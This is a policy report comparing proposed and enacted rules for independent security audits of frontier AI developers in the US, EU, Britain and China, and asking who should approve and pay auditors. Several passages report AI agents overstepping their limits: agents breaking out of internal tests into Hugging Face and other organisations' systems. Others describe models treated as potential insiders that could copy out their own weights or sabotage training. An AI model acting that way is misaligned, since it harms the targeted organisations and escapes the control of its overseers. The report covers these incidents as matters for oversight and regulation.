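Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation. A developer that hired an auditor 90 days late could owe up to $90 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the maximum penalty for defying such an order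 as $10 million a day.

#### State laws

The FRONTIER Act's June forerunner, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have pre-empted, or displaced, state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. According to Trahan's summary, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI and make their own purchasing decisions.

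The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. The bill's timing could have left a gap between state and federal audits. If Congress had passed it in July 2027, the first federal audits would not have been due until July 2028. By then, Illinois might have lost its power to enforce the audits due to begin in January 2028, unless the clause took effect later.

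### Review by the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act would have the government audit models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to let the NSA examine certain models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, and that they would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

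The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

The NSA's review would avoid having a developer choose and pay its own examiner. But like the voluntary reviews under the June executive order, it would examine the model and not the developer's defences. The NSA could find that a model writes excellent attack code without learning that 500 employees can copy the model.

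A review before release would also come too late for some security problems. A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, and a spy could steal the weights in that time. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an internal test. The FRONTIER Act's continuing assessments are better suited to these problems, while the NSA review could stop the release of a model whose abilities make weak security especially dangerous.

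### What happens in January 2027

Neither bill had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pushed for a committee to take it up in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

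Trahan then began to rewrite the bill. Her outline of 19 November would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new version would also add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December.

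The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them and restart the committee process. This will not set the FRONTIER Act back much, since Trahan was rewriting it anyway. The American AI Security Act will have had less than two months to pass by then.

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, while Donald Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the new majorities are likely to press for rules on frontier AI safety, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government.

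Two stronger proposals will compete with Trahan's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside developers, and a MONITOR Act, which would require a licence before release and rely on IVOs. Neither these proposals nor Trahan's new version would override stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

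The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which the voluntary White House Accord also calls for. The first audit required by law is still the one Illinois requires in 2028.

### The argument over mandates

Compulsory audits have bipartisan support. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, argues that safeguards should come before a preventable catastrophe. Nat Purser of AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, praised the FRONTIER Act's audit provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but wanted further changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) took a similar position.

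OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes third-party audits, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes. But a company can support federal audits in principle and still object to a particular state's law or to an auditor's access to its systems.

Much of the public criticism of the federal proposals concerned pre-emption rather than audits. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also opposed that draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after its sponsors narrowed the pre-emption clause.

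#### Cost

An audit takes money and staff time that could go to security itself, but the fee would be small for the developers these measures cover. A $1 million audit would cost a developer at the Illinois threshold 0.2% of its annual revenue.

The audit fee could be a heavier burden under the FRONTIER Act, because a large developer might earn as little as $17 million a year and the same audit would cost 6% of that. But such a developer would also spend more than $300 million a year on AI, so the fee would add only about 0.3% to its spending. Staff time would add to the cost, and a deeper audit would cost more.

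#### Entrenchment

Compulsory audits could protect the biggest companies from competition. A $1 million audit fee is trivial to a developer with $50 billion in revenue but noticeable to one with $500 million. But Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only a handful of companies and does not apply to start-ups.

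This answers the objection for small start-ups, but a developer that has just crossed the threshold may still be unable to hire a good auditor because its larger rivals have hired them all. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to report each year on whether there are enough IVOs and what keeps new ones out, but the report alone would not increase their number.

Exemptions also weaken security. Up to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a model every eight months. If that pace continued, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 calculations today would take one-eighth as many in two years. It would then fall well below the threshold but be just as dangerous if stolen. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

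#### Conflicting state rules

So far, the state laws resemble one another, and only Illinois requires an audit. If other states add their own requirements, a developer serving the whole country could face dozens of audits with different criteria. Obernolte argues for one national standard to prevent this. Illinois law lets the state accept compliance with a suitable federal regime in place of its own, provided that regime includes equivalent audits.

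Trahan's floor would protect Illinois's law from being overridden by a weaker federal one, but developers would still not have a single standard, because any state could demand more. For example, a state might require SL4 protection for the weights when the federal rules require less. The developer would have to meet the higher standard, but one audit could cover both if both governments accepted the same evidence. Governments could reduce the cost of conflicting rules by recognising each other's audits, since much of that cost comes from repeating the same checks.

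#### Weak criteria

The most serious objection is that Congress might require audits before anyone knows how to do them. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the audits in OpenAI's blueprint depend on methods that do not yet exist. Requiring audits without good criteria would make false reassurance more likely.

One reply, which underlies SB 53, is that governments can start with what they know and improve the rules as evidence comes in. This works better for some security questions than others. An auditor can already check whether staff follow a two-person rule, but experts still disagree about which defences would stop a determined state.

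A law could therefore require compliance audits now and add judgements of adequacy as methods improve. The FRONTIER Act moves in that direction, since its IVO assessments would begin only after the government had set rules and licensed an assessor. Illinois largely leaves adequacy to the developer's own framework. A hospital reading the first Illinois report in 2028 should also read the framework, because "substantially complied" may mean that the developer kept strict promises or that it made few.

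## What do the European Union, Britain and China require?

None of the three requires a frontier developer to hire an independent security auditor every year. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers to secure their most advanced models, and since August 2026 officials have been able to demand access to check that they do. Britain relies on developers' cooperation, while China mostly checks the answers that AI services give the public.

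### The European duty to protect a model

The AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

*Article 55*, the Act's main provision on these models (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but Article 55 does not define "adequate".

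The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in more detail how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. A developer must first set a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop a similar attacker.

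This is more specific than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, which let the company choose which attackers to defend against. But the Code lets the developer decide which other attackers to expect, given what its models can do. One developer might prepare for a foreign intelligence service while another decides that SL3 is enough.

The developer must then adopt measures to meet its goal, including:

- a register of every device and location where it stores the weights
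- encryption of the weights, and alerts when someone copies them to a device the company does not manage
- background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights
- a review, at least every six months, of which people and software have access
- isolated environments to stop models from copying themselves out.

The Code includes the last measure because, like the SL5 draft, it treats AI models as possible insiders that might steal their own weights or sabotage training.

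An auditor could check most of these measures. But none of them requires a second person to approve a transfer, so a developer could adopt them all and still be unable to claim that copying the weights takes more than one employee. A developer may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, if it justifies the change to the Commission.

The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

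The Code is stricter about reporting theft than the Illinois law, which would probably not cover a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service. Under the Code, a developer normally has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights.

### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

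Signing the Code makes enforcement more predictable, because the European Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duty to secure any model with systemic risk, but it has to make its own case that its protection is adequate.

### When an outsider has to look

The Code has different rules for outside checks on a model's behaviour and on the company's security. With two exceptions, signatories must let qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

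The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted as a reference. The new model must not create a materially different danger, and it must score no higher than the reference model on tests of relevant abilities, apart from small increases that add no material risk. This exception should rarely help a developer with its most capable new model, which would normally score higher.

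The second exception applies when a developer looks early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. A public call open for 20 business days could count as a sufficient search. The developer can then proceed without an outside evaluator, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the exception to the Commission. Developers could use this exception often if qualified evaluators remain scarce.

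For security, the Code calls for independent validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The developer initially makes that judgement itself, and a company with a large security department is unlikely to call its own experts inadequate. The developer must still reward outsiders who report flaws in its public-facing systems, test the integrity of its staff, and arrange frequent attempts to break in, though its own employees can make those attempts. An outside evaluator could therefore establish that a model is dangerous without anyone outside the company checking who can copy it.

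The Act is less strict than the Code about who tests a model. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. However, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Companies that signed the Code have promised to use outside testers anyway, but a company that has not signed could argue that its own testers are enough.

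For each model, signatories send the Commission a report describing the Security Goal, the measures in place and how they meet the goal. They must also include any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The public gets a summary at most, with sensitive details removed. A hospital would therefore know that the Commission had received the evidence, but not whether the Commission found it convincing.

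### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, it can do so if a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from its scientific panel of independent experts could prompt the second kind of evaluation.

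*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to get access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. A voluntary evaluator has to negotiate for this access, whereas the European Commission can set a deadline and fine a developer that refuses.

It can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. The developer then can't watch the tests and prepare for the next one. But a security team would use the same logs to notice a spy who had taken over an evaluator's account, so switching them off could create a security weakness.

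The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. METR and Apollo Research have recent agreements with developers, so the Commission would have to decide whether those ties disqualify them.

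An evaluation could come close to an independent security audit, since complying with the Act includes protecting the model. But the Commission does not have to carry one out. The rules also focus on access to the model and the systems around it and do not expressly mention staff interviews, so a developer might resist a request to question engineers about shared passwords. The Commission could use a separate power to request documents and written answers, though written answers are weaker evidence than interviews.

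The possible penalties are far larger than those in Illinois. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

The Commission generally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and steps in an investigation restart that period. This helps in security cases, because a theft may remain hidden for years. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

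### What the Commission has done

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other asked about security, independent evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. Its security questions covered physical, human and AI-related threats, much the same subjects an auditor would start with.

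On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A regulator that depends on developers' reports will therefore miss incidents that the developers did not detect.

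KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission's spokesman said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not fined either company by early December.

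#### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Any investigation may run into a legal problem, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal specialists doubt the Act applies to such incidents.

A Commission official, however, told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes with the companies.

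The official's reading would cover an escape, but it fits theft less well. Suppose a spy copies an unreleased model in March, the developer puts it on sale in September, and the thief first uses it in Europe a year later. It is unclear whether the developer broke the law in March by failing to protect a model not yet on the market. Signatories to the Code have promised to protect models throughout their development, which would include March. A developer that has not signed could rely on the exemption.

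#### Whether it has the people

In September the Commission was building its own secure test environments to examine advanced models without relying on developers' statements. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about the project. The test environments would help it study what a model can do, but finding an unrecorded copy of the weights would also require people who can search a developer's storage.

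In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter warned that the AI Office needed many more staff, and they wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would face the strictest duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the computing threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or finds a better one, its evaluators could spend their time on models that few spies would want to steal.

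### Britain

No British law requires a frontier developer to undergo an independent security audit. The government relies mainly on voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute, which, as the same experts noted, has no regulation to enforce.

The British institute has still sometimes had better access than the Commission. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without obtaining access, while the institute had already tested the model. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers. The institute also had staff with enough expertise to make access worthwhile, because it had offered unusually high pay for government jobs and recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

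The Commission's new powers are most useful when a developer withholds a model, as when Anthropic later withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute.

Britain also wants to create a market for private AI auditors. In September 2025 the government published a plan to develop a profession of third-party AI assurance providers. The first steps were voluntary and included a code of ethics, a description of the skills providers need, and work on what information they should be able to see. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The plan could give developers more auditors to choose from, but it did not require them to hire one.

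The British government published a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. ETSI built its European standard on the code's 13 principles. But the code created no inspectorate and no penalty for developers that ignore it.

### China

China requires a "security assessment" of many AI services, but the assessment is mostly about content. The English term can mislead because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

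Rules that took effect in August 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer could train a very capable model and use it internally without this assessment or filing.

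The provider can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. Under technical guidance from February 2024, assessors sample the training data for illegal or harmful material and ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Forbidden content includes discrimination, violations of privacy and incitement to overthrow the state. Officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also test services before approving them.

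The guidance contains some ordinary security measures, such as separating the systems that train a model from those that serve customers. But a service could give 1,000 perfect answers even if every engineer at the company could steal the weights. The assessment mainly protects the public and the state from what the service produces, whereas a security audit checks whether the developer can protect the model from theft.

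China does require outside security tests under a different scheme, which grades information systems by the harm a failure would cause. A licensed body must test systems in the third grade at least once a year. This is closer to a compulsory security audit than the AI assessment is. But the scheme was designed for information systems in general, so a developer could pass without showing that it can protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service.

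### The main arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who examines | What they examine | Compulsory? | Results public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, model tests | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Dangerous abilities and behaviour | For signatories | Summary at most from the developer | Fine if the developer breaches the AI Act |
| EU Code, security checks | The developer, or outsiders if its expertise is inadequate | Protection of weights and infrastructure | For signatories | Summary at most | Fine if the developer breaches the AI Act |
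| EU Commission evaluation | Officials or experts they appoint | Compliance with the Act, or systemic risks | Yes, if the Commission orders it | No general duty to publish | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| British testing | AI Security Institute | Models that developers share | No | Sometimes | None |
| Chinese AI assessment | The provider or a hired tester, then officials | Mainly training data and answers | For many public services | Approved services, but not full test results | Warnings, orders to correct faults, suspension |

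## Who approves the auditors, and who should pay them?

From 2028, Illinois law will require large developers to use a competent auditor. Companies that signed the European Code already need qualified evaluators for many of their models. In both cases, the developer chooses and pays the auditor or evaluator. California has begun to decide who is qualified to do this work, but it does not yet require developers to hire anyone.

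### California's two tiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register, and SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary status called independent verification organization (IVO). The federal FRONTIER Act uses the same name for the assessors it would license, but it is a separate scheme.

#### The register

According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows the framework it published under SB 53 would probably count. But if a hospital paid someone to compare a supplier's storage of model weights with RAND's SL4, that work might not count, and the auditor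 would then not have to register.

Registration seems to test paperwork more than skill, since a firm that had never examined a data centre could apparently supply everything required. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, an applicant provides its name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of its services, and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards.

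The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. An auditor must turn down an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that could reasonably impair its objectivity. It may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

Suppose an engineer runs access controls at a developer until June 2029 and then joins an auditing firm. Under the 12-month rule, the firm cannot put her on an audit of those controls until June 2030. The rule would let her audit a rival's controls straight away, which matters in a field with few experts. But if she still owned shares in her old company, the general rule might stop her, because a bad report on the rival could make her richer.

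Moving from an auditor to a developer it has audited is easier than moving the other way. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job at the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The official digest of the final law mentions a ban on seeking or accepting such a job only while the auditor is taking part in the audit. An auditor who wants to work for the developer could therefore write a lenient report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

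Each report must set out the audit's scope, objectives and limitations, the results and the evidence for them, and remedies for any deficiencies. It must also state whether the company followed its own internal safety standards, and the auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit complied with the law. The section on limitations could keep some readers from wrongly assuming that the audit covered the whole company. But the auditor gives the report to the company under audit, so a hospital would have to ask the developer for a copy.

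Licensed accountants, who already work under professional rules on independence, are exempt from some of the independence and reporting rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. But an accountancy licence is poor evidence that its holder could find an unrecorded copy of a model's weights.

Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct through the register. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a nonprofit with a dozen staff might decide not to register.

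#### Independent verification organizations

Under the law that created the voluntary tier, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant for IVO designation can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The agency must consult working groups on the criteria, and the groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

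The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It has to consider false statements, poor records, conflicts of interest and lapses in the IVO's own cybersecurity. It will need to decide how serious a lapse must be to justify suspension or removal. For example, METR's loss of a digital key for using public models is far less serious than losing a client's list of unfixed security weaknesses.

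An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, though it does not stop a developer that dislikes its report from hiring a different IVO the next year.

The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the framework voluntary, and the law expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO. One reason for developers to buy an audit is that it can count as evidence in a lawsuit, though it does not settle the case. IVOs must report to the state every year on their methods, governance and funding, but they need not report what they found at any developer.

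#### When the scheme starts

SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 gave it until 1 January 2029 to open the register. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, brought both dates forward. Mondaq's summary gives two dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027, possibly because the order identifies the duties by section number.

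The May date applies to the IVO criteria, while the agency has until 1 December 2027 to set up the register. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* describes the order the same way. The register should therefore open a month before the first Illinois audit year begins. The order does not bring forward the ban on unregistered auditors, so registration will be voluntary for 13 months.

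### What California and Virginia may do next

The order also raised the question of whether large developers should have to host IVOs on site for periodic audits. The state's response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, the deadline. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's plan, under which the state would set baseline standards and developers would undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Auditors would probably have to spend much of the year on site to do this.

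Sending unredacted findings to the state would let an official check the evidence behind an audit's conclusion, even if the public still saw only the conclusion. This would fix a weakness of voluntary reviews such as METR's at Anthropic.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical expertise. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to developers itself.

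The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing service. This could work against its other recommendations, because developers would pay a larger surcharge for a deeper, more expensive audit. At 10%, a developer would pay an extra $100,000 on a $1 million audit and $500,000 on a $5 million one. A charge on revenue would raise the same money without giving developers another reason to prefer a shallow audit.

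*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the four outside experts who advised on the report. One of them, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, has long argued for licensed private bodies that check companies against goals set by government. Competition among such bodies can produce better tests, but it can also produce easier ones if developers choose their own auditors. The outcome largely depends on how willing the state is to revoke a licence.

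None of this is law yet, and legislators return on 7 December. Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, and that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses.

Auditors who work on site can lose their independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that someone who receives a million documents can get no more done than someone who receives none. But he warned that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks become friends with the staff they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An audit firm could rotate its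 people every year or so, but each time it would lose knowledge of the company and add another person who knows the company's secrets.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing of independent AI auditors by an existing or new agency, and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 and thinks the technology industry around Washington could make Virginia a good place to start an IVO.

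### How an auditor comes to depend on a client

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, sees a possible conflict of interest when evaluators have contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers will keep working with them.

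METR took no payment for its Hugging Face investigation, so money cannot be the only source of this pressure. The developer also controls access, and an evaluator that loses access to the most advanced models cannot do its work, however well funded it is. Changing who pays will therefore help much less if the developer can still decide who gets access.

The standard example of an auditor depending financially on its client is Arthur Andersen's work for Enron. Enron was an American energy company that hid its debts until it went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 it paid Andersen $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

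The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors risk their reputations when they sign, and points out that Andersen collapsed as a result of the Enron scandal. But Andersen faced the same risk in 2000 and still signed Enron's audit. Enron's fees were only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, though they mattered far more to the partners who ran the account, and those partners made many of the decisions.

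An AI auditor could depend much more heavily than that on a single client. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord spent equally on audits, each would account for 17% of their combined spending. A small audit firm might get half its income from one developer.

At Wirecard, a German payments company, the auditor, EY, relied on its client for evidence. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved the company's financial statements for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee to confirm large balances at a Singapore bank, instead of asking the bank.

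An auditor who accepts a developer's own list of the copies of its weights, without asking the cloud company for its records, makes the same mistake EY made when it didn't check with the bank. Paying EY from a neutral pool would not have helped if it had still failed to check.

### An overseer modelled on the accounting regulator

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. Firms that audit American public companies must register with it. The board sets auditing standards, inspects a selection of each firm's audits, and can fine firms or bar them from the work. Its funding comes mainly from a levy on public companies and brokers, so it does not rely on the auditors it inspects for money.

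US-listed companies still pay their own financial auditors, though a committee of independent directors does the hiring. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) tries to make bad audits risky for the auditor but does not change who pays.

One proposal is to create a similar overseer for AI. It would license auditors, set standards and re-examine some of their finished audits. If an auditor had concluded that two people approve every transfer of the weights, the overseer's inspectors could pick another 25 transfers and check that two people had approved each one. California's agency can investigate alleged violations, but an overseer with its own inspectors could find a bad audit that nobody had complained about.

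The PCAOB's inspection schedule would not suit AI. The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. No AI auditor is likely to have that many frontier developers as clients, so auditors could go three years between inspections, in which time a developer can release several generations of models. The overseer would also need inspectors who understand AI security, and would have to recruit them from the same small group of people that auditors and developers hire from.

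Two decades of inspection have not made financial audits reliable either. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. Inspectors pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Without the PCAOB, investors would not know about most of these failures, but many firms still gathered too little evidence even though they knew inspectors might come.

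The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has published its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. An evaluator can point to it when a developer asks for control over the findings. Buyers cannot use the standard to judge whether an evaluator is competent. An evaluator that insists on the standard may also lose the contract to one that does not, unless a law or a large customer requires everyone to meet it.

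Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, and that nearly 30 countries backed a statement calling for independent evaluations.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its own auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the economists ran with the regulator on 473 of these plants.

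They left about half the plants under the usual system. For the other 233, they changed four things:

- The experiment assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Technicians went back and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (the soot and dust in their smoke), but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as would be expected if someone had made them up so that the plants would pass.

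Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors.

Plants with the new kind of audit also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

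The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. If the repeat measurements had most of the effect, a government could let AI developers keep paying their auditors and simply re-check the results. Re-checks alone would achieve less than hoped if most of the effect came from the random assignment.

### What carries over to AI

A central pool would remove the same temptation in AI as it did in Gujarat. If an official decides who audits a developer next year, the developer cannot reward a lenient report with another contract. But random assignment works best with many auditors. Suppose only four teams can judge the security of model weights, and two of them have worked for the developer in the past year, which disqualifies them. The official must then draw from the other two, and the developer has an even chance of guessing which one will be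 chosen.

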